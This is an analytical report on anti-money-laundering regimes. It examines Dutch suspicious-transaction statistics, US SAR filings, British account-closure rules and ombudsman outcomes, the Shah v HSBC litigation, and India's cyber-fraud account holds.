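DNB's effect on the number of reports is clearest outside the banks. Credit card companies filed 10,771 reports in 2023 and more than 420,000 in 2024. FIU-the Netherlands' *2025 Annual review* explains that DNB had instructed them to report all forms of fraud, including past cases where necessary. That instruction accounts for more than a third of the growth in all Dutch reports between those two years.

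### Five times as many reports, about as many suspicions

The financial intelligence unit receives reports from banks, payment firms, casinos and others. It passes the reports it declares suspicious to investigators and the intelligence services.

| Year | Reports received | Declared suspicious that year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 722,247 | 103,947 | 14% |
| 2021 | 1,230,411 | 96,676 | 8% |
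| 2022 | 1,896,176 | 91,893 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,334,167 | 180,578 | 8% |
| 2024 | 3,484,373 | 118,408 | 3% |
| 2025 | 3,055,362 | 92,043 | 3% |

Much of the nearly fivefold fall has causes other than worse reports. Banks filed only 630,461 of the 2025 reports. Payment firms filed about 1.4 million, and 90% of theirs had no connection with the Netherlands beyond passing through a Dutch company. Firms also count reports differently. If a criminal takes money from a victim in 100 payments, one bank may file a single report and another 100.

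The law also requires firms to report some transactions automatically, such as credit card payments above €15,000. These made up 60% of the reports in 2025 but only about 13% of those declared suspicious, based on percentages from FIU-the Netherlands. This means that about 0.7% of the automatic reports were declared suspicious, compared with 6.6% of the reports that firms filed on their own judgement. These rates are approximate because some of the transactions declared suspicious in 2025 will have been reported in earlier years. Still, the reports filed on firms' own judgement were about ten times as likely to be declared suspicious, so the overall 3% is a poor guide to how well banks choose whom to report.

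The unit's capacity probably explains much of the rest. It received almost five times as many reports in 2024 as in 2020 but declared only 14% more transactions suspicious. In 2024 about 64 of its staff did the central work of deciding which transactions were suspicious, or some 54,000 reports each and nearly 250 every working day. The eight audited banks had about 13,000 people working against money laundering, roughly 200 for each of those analysts.

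### How the unit chooses what to read

The unit first uses a partly automated process to compare all incoming reports with lists of people whom investigators already suspect. If a name matches, the unit normally declares the transaction suspicious and passes it on. Analysts then search the remaining reports for themes that the police and other services prioritize, and choose which results to investigate. They can consult tax, property, company and police records, and ask the bank questions. A colleague checks the conclusion, and a member of the management team makes the final declaration.

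The auditors found that analysts could not review every report and that the unit kept no record of which ones they had looked at. It had no risk score or manual to help them choose, so two analysts could select different reports from the same search. Similarly, staff at U.S. Bank picked out a few alerts and left the rest unread. The unit does match every report against the lists, but that can only find people already under suspicion.

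The unit has no record of what analysts read, so it cannot tell from the 3% how many reports were worth filing. In 2025 matching produced 47,047 of the suspicious transactions, about half. The other 45,000 or so came from analysts' own work and from investigators' requests, and they equal about 1.5% of the reports that did not match. If analysts read one in ten of those reports, about 15% of what they read was suspicious. If they read one in 50, the figure was 75%, and if they read half, it was 3%. Either of the first two rates would suggest that the unit was missing many suspicious transactions in the unread reports, though probably fewer than those rates imply, since analysts search where they expect to find something. The third would suggest that most reports were of little use.

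### The official replies

In February 2026 the ministers of finance and of justice replied to the audit. They agreed that the approach to money laundering had not worked well in recent years, but said their May 2025 programme already dealt with many of the audit's conclusions. They defended DNB's focus on banks in repair programmes, arguing that a risk-based supervisor should give priority to the banks with the weakest controls. They have a point, but it doesn't explain why the repair programmes lasted so long or why so few examinations mentioned needless checks.

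The auditors replied that the ministers' ambitions were not new. The government had promised more risk-based checks in 2019, 2022 and 2025. The third programme had dropped the earlier goal of learning more about results, and the ministers restored it only in a letter that December. DNB promised to work with the unit on the quality of banks' reports, but did not respond to the conclusion that its supervision was still only partly based on risk.

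The finance minister went further in June 2026, in written answers to a parliamentary committee, published as Vaste commissie voor Financiën's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026). He denied that the Dutch approach was ineffective and said the auditors had found only a lack of insight into its results. In fact, their main conclusion was that the approach is "insufficiently effective and efficient", although the Netherlands Court of Audit's English summary uses milder wording, describing effectiveness and efficiency as "open to improvement". But the minister was right about the evidence. If nobody has measured how much laundering the system prevents, the auditors could show that it was wasteful in places, but not that it was ineffective overall.

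His own evidence was a favourable 2022 evaluation by FATF, the international standard-setter, which covered effectiveness but came before most of the growth in reports. Asked how many cases had led to prosecution, he said the prosecution service had no specific figures for suspicious transactions reported by banks. He added that such reports can also support an investigation already under way, so counting prosecutions would understate their value.

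He also rejected the comparison of 13,000 bank staff with 64 analysts, because banks have to monitor all their customers' payments while the unit handles only what the banks report. That difference explains why banks need far more people, but it doesn't show whether 64 analysts are enough for more than three million reports. The banks reported a total of about 16,000 staff on this work in 2024 and under 14,000 in 2025, figures he could not verify. A working group has been trying since late 2025 to find ways to measure results.

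### A fine for doing too little

Sixteen days after those answers, DNB announced that it had fined ABN AMRO €8.5 million over its checks on some high-risk customers between September 2023 and September 2024. Xinhua's *Dutch bank ABN AMRO fined over shortcomings in anti-money laundering framework* (2026) reports that DNB found the bank's monitoring "insufficiently critical, thorough and decisive". DNB (2026) illustrated the failings with five customer files. ABN AMRO said it had since taken further measures to strengthen its controls. Days later DNB (2026) announced that it had fined the payment firm CCV €2.65 million, because CCV's monitoring system had not worked properly for a long time and the firm had not sufficiently investigated the alerts it did raise.

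The ABN AMRO fine is compatible with DNB's newer policy, because a supervisor can ask for more scrutiny of risky customers and less of everyone else. It was also small, at roughly one day's profit for the bank in early 2026. But both fines were for doing too little. They show compliance managers that DNB may open five files and penalize a bank for what is missing, and there is no comparable case of a bank fined for asking too much. The safest response for a bank is still to check more customers than necessary, including those DNB would prefer it to leave alone.

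### Four million reports in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the Dutch step in which the unit declares a transaction suspicious. Investigators search FinCEN's database when they need to. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), a consultancy's summary of official figures, reports that financial firms filed more than 4.105 million suspicious activity reports in 2025, a record and almost 8% more than the year before. Banks, savings associations and credit unions filed about 2.2 million of them. The reason they gave most often was suspicion about the source of funds, followed by transactions with no apparent lawful purpose. Both reasons describe activity the bank could not explain, which fits with defensive reporting, though real laundering would often look the same to a bank.

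FinCEN has surveyed the agencies that use its reports and other services to find out whether investigators value them. According to GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024), response rates from 2018 to 2022 were only 2 to 10%, and FinCEN did not check whether respondents differed from non-respondents. Either satisfied or dissatisfied users may have been more likely to reply, so the results are weak evidence either way. FinCEN redesigned the surveys for 2025 and has asked its contractor to analyse this bias.

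GAO also asked the Justice Department to develop a way of tracking the outcomes of money laundering investigations across the government. The department agreed and gave the work to a group of drug and organised crime task forces, which began linking their database with those of other agencies. The department closed the task forces in 2025, before they had finished. As of GAO's latest update, the recommendation was still open, so the United States has no overall figure for what the four million reports filed each year contribute.

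### The value of a report nobody has read

The strongest evidence that the reports are valuable comes from criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. In 2025 they searched the database more than 3.9 million times, using it in 94% of their cases. In nearly 80% of their investigations, banks or other firms had filed a suspicious activity report linked to the main subject. The investigators reported a 98% conviction rate in cases that used the data, and more than $450 million in forfeited assets.

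These figures show that investigators use the reports heavily, which the Dutch 3% could not measure, but they don't show how many cases would have failed without the reports. An agency that routinely searches the database will find reports about most of its suspects, and banks may have filed some of those reports only after learning of the investigation. U.S. Bank, for example, filed its first report on Scott Tucker after prosecutors subpoenaed it. The conviction rate is also hard to interpret without the rate for cases that didn't use the reports.

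The Dutch unit keeps each report for five years. If it matches a stored report to someone under investigation, the report may reveal a bank account or business contact that the police did not know about. Even an automatic report of a large card payment, which means little by itself, can show what a suspect owns or buys. A bank cannot know when it files a report whether the customer will later be investigated.

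This is a good reason not to judge reports by how many lead straight to an investigation. It also makes a report with standard wording more useful than it looks, since matching needs only a name or an account number. But the same argument would justify reporting anyone, because any customer might become a suspect one day. It needs a limit based on what each extra report adds. A report about someone with unexplained loans probably adds more than one about a woman who received €153 from her relatives.

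Because the reports are secret, an innocent customer never learns that she was reported and cannot correct what the bank said about her. Her name stays in the database for years. If she later becomes a suspect by mistake, a search will turn up the report, which will seem to confirm the suspicion. In some of the fictional Dutch examples, the bank also closed the customer's account, and a later discovery about someone else does not compensate her for that.

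The Dutch unit could measure the benefit with data it already holds. It deletes reports after five years, so for each year's reports it could publish how many it had declared suspicious by then, broken down by the reason for the report. This would count reports that proved useful only after three or four years, and show which kinds rarely proved useful.

### What a bank cannot learn from silence

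Banks know how many reports they file but rarely learn what came of them. Suppose a rule about cash deposits leads a bank to report 1,000 customers, of whom 60 are laundering money, while a rule about small transfers between relatives leads it to report another 1,000, of whom two are. If the bank knew this, it could drop the second rule, which would spare 998 innocent people but miss two launderers. Without outcomes, it knows only that each rule produced 1,000 reports. The second rule may even look better if the customers it flags have few documents, because the bank's investigators will then more often conclude that they cannot rule out laundering.

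More advanced software does not solve this. A model trained on investigators' past decisions learns which customers they reported, so it will repeat their mistakes and may seem accurate because it agrees with them. Closing a customer's account also removes evidence about whether the suspicion was right. Two more years of payments might have shown that they were harmless, but the customer now makes them through another bank or in cash, and the first bank's records show only that a suspicious customer left.

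The Dutch unit tells banks which parts of a report were clear and usable, and says this demonstrably led to better reports at one bank. But it has one relationship manager for the whole banking sector, and it says it has no legal basis for telling a bank why it declared a particular transaction suspicious. DNB receives only quarterly counts of each bank's reports and of how many the unit declared suspicious. DNB can read the reports at the banks, but the auditors found that it checked only whether a bank had filed a report, not how good it was.

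Closer cooperation has produced better results. In the Fintell Alliance, analysts from the unit and several banks work in one place to map criminal networks. The unit credits the alliance with finding thousands of suspicious transactions worth hundreds of millions of euros, which it says would otherwise have taken much longer to find or been missed. The auditors did not check this claim. The alliance also concentrates on known or suspected networks, so banks learn more from it about what criminals do than about which of their own rules flag innocent people.

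Telling banks the outcome of every report would create its own problems. A bank that knew the police were interested in a customer might close the account and alert him. If a bank heard nothing, it might assume the customer had been cleared when no analyst had opened the report.

The unit could avoid both problems by thoroughly investigating a random sample of reports and telling banks only the totals for each type of rule. If it investigated 1,000 reports a year, about 16 for each of its 64 analysts, it could estimate the share that were well founded to within about 1.5 percentage points if the true figure were 6%. For a single rule, a sample of 100 would leave a margin of nearly five points, so the unit would have to start with the rules that produce the most reports. A thorough investigation can also miss a competent launderer, but it would be much better evidence than hearing nothing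 back.

From July 2027, new EU rules will give the unit more scope to send information to supervisors and feedback to banks. It will still need staff to do this, and by 2025 it had assigned only one of its 128.5 posts to advising banks.

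## Contesting a closed account when the bank may not explain

Banks seldom learn from the authorities whether a suspicion was right, but the customer could often tell them. The café owner could have produced a festival contract and an invoice for the coffee roaster if she had known which payments worried the bank, but the tipping-off rule limits what a bank may say. Britain is a useful example of how far a customer can get despite that rule, because its courts have decided what a suspicious bank must prove and its ombudsman can read files that the customer cannot.

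### What a British bank may say

Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, bank employees commit an offence, punishable by up to two years in prison, if they reveal a report or an investigation in a way likely to prejudice an investigation. The words "likely to prejudice" leave some room to talk, since many reports lead to no investigation. But an employee can't know what the police are planning, so staying silent is the only way to avoid risking prison. *UK Payment Accounts* (2023), a review by the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, states that a bank that refuses someone a basic account over suspected crime has a legal duty to limit what it tells the applicant.

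The Act also forbids a bank to move money that it suspects comes from crime, unless it has reported the suspicion and asked permission from the financial intelligence unit at the National Crime Agency. If the unit does not refuse within seven working days, the bank may go ahead. If it refuses, the bank must wait another 31 days while investigators decide whether to ask a court to freeze the money. Since 2017, courts have been able to extend that wait by up to 186 days.

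Suppose the café owner banks in Leeds and orders a £20,000 transfer on Monday 1 June 2026, and the bank reports it that day. If the unit does not object, the hold ends by 10 June. If it refuses on 10 June, the hold lasts until 10 July. The longest possible extension would keep the hold in place until 12 January 2027.

Meanwhile the customer sees only that a payment has not arrived. Call-centre staff may know no more than she does, and the bank has a reason not to tell them, because employees cannot disclose a report they don't know about. A customer in New Zealand, where banks work under similar rules, told the consumer group Consumer NZ that he found all his accounts locked after confirming by phone that a transfer was genuine. When he called the next day, an employee told him that the person responsible was unavailable and that someone would ring within two hours, but nobody did.

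### How many accounts banks close, and why

Account closures became a political issue in Britain in 2023, when Nigel Farage, the former leader of the UK Independence Party, said that the private bank Coutts had moved to close his accounts partly because of his views. He had obtained Coutts's internal papers through a data protection request. Any customer can make such a request, but a bank may withhold material if releasing it would hinder the detection of crime, so these requests work best for people whom the bank does not suspect. An independent review later found no evidence of political discrimination at Coutts but criticised its communication, according to City AM's *Business 'debanking' complaints nearly double in a year*.

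The FCA responded by asking 34 banks and payment firms for data. In the year to June 2023, the middle half of these firms closed between 0.2% and 3.4% of their personal accounts and between 1% and 6.9% of their business accounts. The most common reasons were inactivity and concerns about financial crime. The FCA gave ranges because the firms' figures were too inconsistent for a reliable average.

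The FCA does not routinely collect the number of accounts that banks close, but it asks firms how many customers they dropped mainly because of financial crime. The FCA's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026) puts that number at 453,230 for 2024/25, up from 408,218 the year before and 45,091 in 2016/17. Some of this tenfold rise probably reflects growth in online fraud, which relies on accounts that pass on stolen money, so it does not mean that banks make ten times as many mistakes. The FCA does not publish how many of these customers were innocent, and it could not work that out from the return.

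The FCA's *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2024) examined how firms make these decisions. A common reason was "non-specific financial crime concerns", meaning a general worry about a type of customer or the cost of checking that type. Many firms changed the reasons they had first given after staff went back to the files. Some had put a large proportion of cases under "other". Some files were too brief to show why the firm had acted, and some firms had not kept the files.

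Representatives of Muslim communities told the FCA they were concerned that banks were more likely to reject applicants with "Muslim-sounding" names. The FCA did not test this. It told firms with automated application screening to check whether their systems produce worse results for particular groups.

A British firm may also refuse or drop a customer because checking her costs too much, unless the account is a basic one. So the café owner might lose her account even if she proved that every payment was legitimate.

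### What the ombudsman can see

A customer who cannot get an explanation from the bank can complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, an independent body that settles disputes with financial firms. The service is open to individuals, small businesses and small charities, and has a dedicated team for account closures. Its rules let it accept evidence in confidence and give the customer only a summary or an edited version. An investigator can therefore read why the bank was suspicious and check whether it followed its own terms. If the bank treated the customer unfairly, the ombudsman can order it to pay compensation, keep the account open or reopen it.

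The customer still has to argue her case without knowing what the bank has said about her. The ombudsman can partly make up for this by asking the questions she would have asked. In a case like Sergio Ramirez's, an investigator with the file could compare the birth dates and clear the customer without her help. The café owner's file would not mention the festival, so the investigator would have to ask her about the cash. He could do this without revealing anything by requesting evidence for all large payments from the past six months, including those that nobody suspects.

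The ombudsman also depends on what the bank wrote down. If the file contains as little as some of those the FCA read, an investigator cannot tell whether the bank had a good reason at the time or staff supplied one later. The investigator can hold the lack of a record against the bank, which gives banks some incentive to keep better records.

The ombudsman is also slow. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*, it settled just under half of its cases within three months in 2025/26. Many customers will have lost the account by then. A final decision binds the bank once the customer accepts it, but the ombudsman cannot enforce it, so a customer whose bank ignores it has to go to court. The service's *Independent Assessors Annual Report* found that customers do not learn this early enough.

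### Why a 36% uphold rate is not a 36% error rate

The ombudsman received 3,858 complaints about account closures in 2023/24, 44% more than the year before, according to a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee reported by City AM. It upheld 36% of closure complaints, up from 27% or less in each of the previous three years. Its newer figures cover broader categories. In 2025/26 it received about 32,900 complaints about current accounts, and it upheld 30% of complaints about all products.

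Few customers complain when a bank closes their account. Even if every closure complaint in 2023/24 had concerned suspected financial crime, there would have been fewer than one for every 100 customers whom banks dropped for that reason. Those who complained are unlikely to be typical of the rest, so their cases don't show that banks get about a third of all closures wrong.

Let *w* be the share of closures that are wrong and *u* the share of complaints that the ombudsman upholds. Suppose customers whose accounts were wrongly closed are *k* times as likely to complain as those whose accounts were rightly closed. If the ombudsman always decides correctly, then *w* / (1 − *w*) = (1 / *k*) × *u* / (1 − *u*). With *u* at 36%, *w* depends almost entirely on *k*, which nobody has measured.

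| Wrongly closed customers are | Share of all closures that are wrong |
|---|---|
| half as likely to complain | 53% |
| equally likely | 36% |
| 5 times as likely | 10% |
| 20 times as likely | 3% |

*k* seems most likely to be well above 1, because innocent customers have a grievance and fraudsters have a reason to avoid attention. But a launderer whose money is stuck may well complain, and an innocent person who speaks little English or has never heard of the ombudsman may just open an account elsewhere. The true share is probably well below 36%, but how far below cannot be determined from these figures.

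The formula also assumes that an upheld complaint means a wrong closure, which is often untrue. A complaint can also fail when the bank has closed an innocent customer's accounts. In the New Zealand Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank entitled to close customer's accounts despite her innocence in fraudulent transaction*, a woman had received $1,756 from a fraud. The ombudsman accepted that she had nothing to do with the fraud, but still found the closure reasonable because the bank's terms allowed it.

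The other customer won at least part of his case because the bank was slow. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank too slow to unfreeze accounts after receiving information about dispute* (2025) describes a company director whose bank froze all three of his accounts over $2,000 in disputed payments. He promptly sent evidence that the dispute was among directors, but the bank took 16 days to lift the freeze and held the last $360 for seven more weeks. An uphold rate therefore measures how often the ombudsman finds that a bank treated a complainant unfairly, not how often the bank's suspicion was mistaken, since a bank can act unfairly on a sound suspicion or fairly on a mistaken one.

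### Notice and reasons since April 2026

After the Coutts affair, the government promised customers more warning and better explanations. *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* took effect on 28 April 2026 as a result. A bank that ends an open-ended payment contract must now give at least 90 days' notice, up from two months. In the notice, the bank must explain its reasons in enough detail for the customer to understand them, and tell the customer how to complain to the bank and, if eligible, to the ombudsman.

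These rules cover only contracts made on or after that date. Under older contracts, the bank can still close an account with two months' notice and without giving reasons. Most adults opened their accounts before 2026, so the change will apply to them only if they switch accounts.

The larger gap is that a bank doesn't have to send any notice if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used, is using or will use its service in connection with a serious crime, including fraud and money laundering. It is also exempt if it cannot complete the identity and background checks required by law. This could affect an organisation whose volunteer board answers a letter late, like the mosque in the Dutch auditors' example. If a customer harasses staff or gave false information when opening the account, the bank must still explain the closure but need not wait 90 days. Where the notice rules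 conflict with another legal duty, such as the ban on tipping off, the other duty prevails.

The people whom monitoring software flags are therefore the least likely to benefit. Under the exemption, the bank does not even have to mention the ombudsman in the notice, although a sentence on how to complain would reveal nothing if every customer whose account was closed received it.

As the new rules cover more contracts, a bank's silence will also become more informative. If most customers get a detailed letter, someone who gets none can guess that the bank suspects a crime. The guess could be wrong, since banks also stay silent after a failed background check, but a professional launderer would make it sooner than the café owner.

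### What HSBC had to prove

The rules refer to "reasonable grounds", a stricter test than the one for holding up a payment. The leading case on the payment test began in 2006, when Jayesh Shah, a businessman based in Zimbabwe, asked HSBC's private bank in London to send $28 million to Switzerland. The bank suspected that the money came from crime and reported it. Brett Wilson's *Claim against bank arising from suspicious activity reports fails* recounts that the bank made four more reports over the next five months. Shah and his wife sued, saying the delays had cost them more than $300 million.

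In 2010 the Court of Appeal ruled that HSBC could not end the case early with only a statement from its solicitor that the bank had been suspicious. According to LCCSA's *(1) Jayesh Shah (2) Shaleetha Mahabeer v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2010), a summary by an association of London defence solicitors, the customers could require the bank to prove at trial that it had suspected them. The suspicion did not have to be reasonable, because English courts ask only whether the person making the report thought there was a more than fanciful possibility of crime.

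The Shahs then wanted HSBC to disclose more than the internal memos and messages it had handed over with staff names removed. In 2011 the Court of Appeal sided with the bank. Clifford Chance's *Suspicious Minds* (2011) explains that a bank must disclose enough to show that it had the necessary suspicion when it made the report, and that how much is enough depends on the facts.

Mr Justice Supperstone dismissed the claim after hearings that ran from November 2011 to March 2012. Macfarlanes' *Suspicious minds* (2012) reports that he found an unwritten term in every contract between a bank and its customer, which lets the bank delay a payment it finds suspicious while it waits for official permission. According to LCCSA's summary of the 2012 judgment, the bank did not have to tell the customer about its reports, and had to refuse if telling him might amount to tipping off.

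An English court will therefore check that somebody was suspicious but not whether they had good reason to be. This is weak protection for a customer with an overcautious bank, though it does rule out some abuses, such as holding up a payment for commercial reasons and inventing a suspicion afterwards. The requirement may also matter more as banks automate, because if software held a payment and nobody at the bank had formed a view, the bank might have no suspicion to prove. EU data protection law deals with decisions by software more directly.

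The case also showed that secrecy and a fair hearing are compatible. The Shahs' lawyers read the bank's internal messages and questioned its evidence, and the judge decided the case on the facts. But the case took almost six years and went to the Court of Appeal twice, and few people would pursue a dispute over an ordinary account that far.

### A jeweller in Auckland and a dealer in San Diego

Penelope Barnhill has made jewellery for more than 30 years and had banked with the state-owned Kiwibank for about ten. In September 2025, while she was on holiday, the bank emailed to ask for proof of identity because it regarded jewellery as a high-risk trade. She ignored the email. In November the bank emailed again to warn that it would freeze her accounts, and she sent what it asked for. Jeweller, a trade magazine that summarised an investigation by the news site Stuff, reports that Kiwibank froze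 the accounts anyway, four days before its own deadline. She found out when her automatic payments failed.

Kiwibank lifted the freeze for five days, asked for more documents and removed the last restrictions in December. By then the dispute had run into the Christmas season, when Barnhill earns 65 to 80% of her annual income. When she complained, Kiwibank offered her $100, then $250, then $1,000. She took the complaint to the Banking Ombudsman, which issued preliminary findings in mid-2026. It found that the bank had frozen the accounts too early, had not told her and had not dealt properly with her attempts to sort it out. It also found that the bank had the right to check her, that she had suffered no material financial hardship and that $1,000 was reasonable. Barnhill disputed this, and had until 15 July to respond before the findings became final.

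Kyle Horn, who owns a precious-metals business in San Diego, had about $50,000 in a Bank of America account when the bank suddenly closed it. *Frozen or stolen* (Place, 2026) reports that 18 months later he still had not got the money back and was suing the bank, partly to win protections for other customers. This is Horn's version of events, and the court had not yet decided who was right. If he is right, a British bank would have struggled to hold the money that long on the strength of a report alone, because it would have had to release the money after about seven and a half months unless investigators had obtained a court order.

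Kiwibank was checking a customer's background and could say what information it wanted, so the ombudsman could compare the bank's deadline with the date of the freeze and find a clear mistake. Such a mistake is harder to see when a bank acts on a suspicion. Still, Barnhill got findings within months without suing, while Horn depends on a court.

The United States has no ombudsman who can order a bank to reopen an account, and its courts are a slow and uncertain substitute. In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit refused to revive a proposed class action that accused Bank of America of discriminating against Iranian citizens. The bank had closed the plaintiff's account in error, but the plaintiff did not show that it had acted with ill will (Price, *BofA Shielded In Iranian Bias Suit, 9th Circ. Says*, 2026). In August more than 100,000 Californians won the right to a trial over their claim that the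 same bank wrongly cut off their pandemic unemployment benefit cards (Daily Journal, *Bank of America to face trial over California EDD debit card fraud*, 2026).

An American court would also see less than the judge in the Shah case did, because the US ban on disclosing suspicious activity reports generally applies even in a lawsuit. Seth DuCharme of the law firm Bracewell (2026) said banks will "always" lean towards conservative compliance.

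### What secrecy protects, and when

The case for secrecy is strong at the start of an investigation, when a launderer who learned of a report could still move the money. Explanations could also teach criminals how the software works. Someone who controls 20 accounts would learn a good deal about its thresholds if the bank explained why it closed each one.

The first argument is much weaker once the bank acts. A launderer whose payment has been stuck for a month knows that something is wrong, as does one whose money is frozen under India's cyber-fraud holds. If the bank closes the account and pays out the balance, he can move the money whatever the letter says. He still does not know whether the police are interested in him or which payments made the bank suspicious.

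An innocent customer mainly needs to know which payments to explain, and the US regulators' September statement lets banks tell her. In *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure*, Pratt (2026) argues that explanations should be compulsory. That would help most customers, but it would need an exception for active investigations, and a bank's silence would then hint at an investigation, as it does in Britain. Banks can avoid most of this problem by routinely asking customers about unusual payments, including many customers they do not suspect, before deciding whether to close an account. The bank can then consider the café owner's answer before it decides, and a launderer learns little from a question that thousands of other people also received.

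In some cases the bank still cannot safely question the customer, and a reviewer with access to the file is then the best available check. The British ombudsman shows that this can work without warning suspects. Courts that deal with secret intelligence go further and appoint a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who sees the secret evidence and argues for the person who cannot see it. Appointing one for each of the 450,000 closures a year would cost far too much, but the ombudsman could give one of its own staff the same task in the few cases where the file is secret and the harm is severe.

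Neither kind of reviewer helps people who never complain. The FCA could cover them by having investigators examine a random sample of closures each year, whether or not the customer objected. If 10% of closures were unjustified, a sample of 500 would give an estimate of that share accurate to within about 2.6 percentage points. Customers would not need to know about the review, and the ombudsman could order banks to reopen accounts they had wrongly closed.

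## Freezing accounts first and asking later: cyber-fraud holds in India

In India, a bank may block a customer's money because a stranger in another state has reported a fraud, whereas a British bank must at least suspect its own customer before it holds up a payment. Software traces the stolen money between accounts, and banks put a hold on it in each account it reaches. Some of those accounts belong to fraudsters, but others belong to traders who sold real goods to someone spending stolen money.

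The policy responds to large cybercrime losses. Gupta (2026), in *The Power to Freeze Money, and the Governance to Wield It*, cites a Home Ministry figure of about ₹225 billion for 2025, more than three-quarters of it lost to investment scams.

### How a stranger's complaint reaches an account

When a victim reports a loss to the National Cybercrime Reporting Portal, the complaint goes into a system that links police forces with banks and payment firms. The Indian Cybercrime Coordination Centre, a Home Ministry body, runs the system. The software finds the account that received the victim's money, called the first layer, then the accounts that the first one paid, and so on, marking as much of the missing sum as it can trace. Banks put a hold, or lien, on the marked money. In the past they often blocked the whole account as well.

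Suppose a victim loses ₹100,000. The fraudster withdraws ₹40,000 in cash, sends ₹35,000 to an accomplice and spends ₹25,000 on a phone from a shop. The shop then pays its wholesaler ₹20,000. In the payment data, the shop and the accomplice look alike, since both received part of the stolen money, and the trail may lead to the wholesaler too.

Kushwaha (2026), a lawyer in Delhi, describes a case from his practice in *Problem With CFCFRMS*. An architecture firm in Kochi, in southern India, found that more than ₹1.35 million (roughly $15,000) was on hold across two of its accounts. The bank said only that police in Mumbai had ordered the hold after a complaint by a man from Gujarat, and it would not share the order. The police ignored the firm's calls and emails.

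The marked payments were at layers 9 and 10 of the trail. One was an advance from a genuine client, and the other was a transfer from the firm's own account. The software had apparently traced the same money from one of the firm's accounts to the other. If so, and if the bank held the sum in both accounts, it blocked the same money twice.

The further money travels, the more likely it is to have reached someone innocent. Suppose the first account, at layer 1, belongs to the fraudster, and each later transfer has a 20% chance of passing the money to an honest person, after which it stays among honest people. The chance that it is still in criminal hands is 80% at layer 2, 41% at layer 5 and 13% at layer 10. If a professional gang moved money mainly among its own accounts, the chance of it reaching an honest person would be lower. At 5% per transfer, the money would have a 63% chance of still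 being in criminal hands at layer 10. Nobody has published the real rates, but a hold at layer 10 needs more checking than one at layer 1.

Kushwaha, who represents account holders, says that no person looks at a flagged transaction before the hold and that the police show little diligence afterwards. He gives no figures, but Indian courts have had to remind police to state the amount they want held, which suggests that many requests went out with little thought. Banks could often see that an account belonged to an established business, yet they normally followed the instruction.

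The bank also could not lift the hold on its own. The customer needed either written clearance from the investigating officer or a court order. The officer and the magistrate with jurisdiction were usually in the state where the victim had complained, which could be thousands of kilometres away.

### Money stopped and accounts frozen

The system had saved more than ₹71 billion by 31 October 2025 through about 2.3 million complaints, or about ₹31,000 per complaint, according to Home Ministry figures in SuperKalam's *Cyber fraud cases*, a news digest for exam candidates. Indians lost nearly ₹530 billion to cyber fraud over six years. If the two figures cover the same period, the system stopped about 13% of the fraud.

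Money counted as "saved" has not necessarily been returned to victims. Kushwaha says victims often learn that police have found part of their money but cannot get it back. The figure presumably also includes money held in innocent traders' accounts, in which case wrongful holds make the system look more successful.

India does not seem to publish how many accounts are frozen or how many holds prove wrong. Gupta cites a report that authorities had put 3.29 million mule accounts on a national suspect registry by June 2026. A mule account is one that fraudsters use to move stolen money, with or without the owner's knowledge. Because the registry counts suspects, it is of little use for estimating how many innocent people lost access to their money. Kushwaha estimates that thousands of innocent people have their accounts frozen every day, but gives no source.

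The Cybercrime Coordination Centre could work out the error rate from its own records. For each layer, it would need to count the holds that ended in a refund to a victim, those that police lifted because the account holder was innocent, and those that lapsed. Lapsed holds would be the hardest to interpret, because a hold can lapse without anyone having investigated it.

### What the courts allow

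People who could afford a lawyer went to the High Courts, which can order a bank to release money. The Allahabad High Court in Uttar Pradesh, in the north, has said it is "flooded" with petitions about frozen accounts. *Allahabad High Court Directs Banks To Follow MHA SOP For Frozen Accounts* (Upadhyay, 2026) reports the court's August ruling on Ritesh Yadav, who supplies construction material on commission. Police in Karnataka, in the south, had linked ₹36,000 in one of his accounts to a disputed transaction. The freeze spread to his accounts at other banks, and he could no longer pay suppliers.

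Yadav offered to leave the ₹36,000 blocked if he could use the rest. The court ordered this because nothing connected his other money with a crime. It relied on principles it had set out in February 2026 in a case brought by a medical shop. Under India's code of criminal procedure, police may ask a bank to hold a stated sum but not to block the whole account, and a notice that names no amount is illegal. Police must also give the bank the case details and inform a magistrate.

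The order was directed at the banks, so Yadav could get relief where he lived without travelling to Karnataka. But few people will go to a High Court over ₹36,000, and a ruling about one customer does not release anyone else's money.

The Kerala High Court (2026) has consistently told banks to limit holds to the amounts in the police request, unless the bank itself suspects that the customer is using the account for cybercrime or as a mule. A ruling summarised by TaxTMI also lets banks freeze an account briefly without notice if they have reasonable grounds for suspicion. One account in that case took in about ₹19 million and paid out ₹15.6 million within a few months.

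The exception makes sense for an account like that, since the rest of the balance may belong to other victims. But it could also undo the rule. If the police request or an alert from the bank's own software counts as enough suspicion, the bank can still freeze a trader's whole account.

### What the Home Ministry changed

On 2 January 2026, the Home Ministry issued a new procedure that makes holding the disputed sum the normal response and freezing the whole account the exception. Previously, according to Kushwaha, a dispute over as little as ₹10 could block an account containing hundreds of thousands of rupees.

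The procedure also lets customers complain to their bank, which checks the customer and, where appropriate, forwards the complaint to the police through an online module within seven days. The investigating officer considers it, a district officer can review it, and a state officer hears appeals. Kushwaha says a complaint moves up automatically if nobody responds within 15 days.

For frauds below ₹50,000, police can arrange a refund to the victim without a court order, and banks must lift a hold after 90 days if no court has ordered it to continue. The quicker refunds help victims, but a trader whose account contains the money may lose the chance to put his case to a judge before it is taken.

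Kushwaha identifies several omissions. Nobody has to tell customers about a hold, so they normally find out when a payment fails. A customer in Delhi whose hold came from Telangana still has to deal with the Telangana police. Kushwaha also reads the 90-day limit as applying only to smaller frauds, which would leave holds for larger frauds in place until the investigation ends. If the limit is broader than he thinks, this last gap is much smaller. He proposes requiring police to get a court's permission to extend any hold beyond 90 days.

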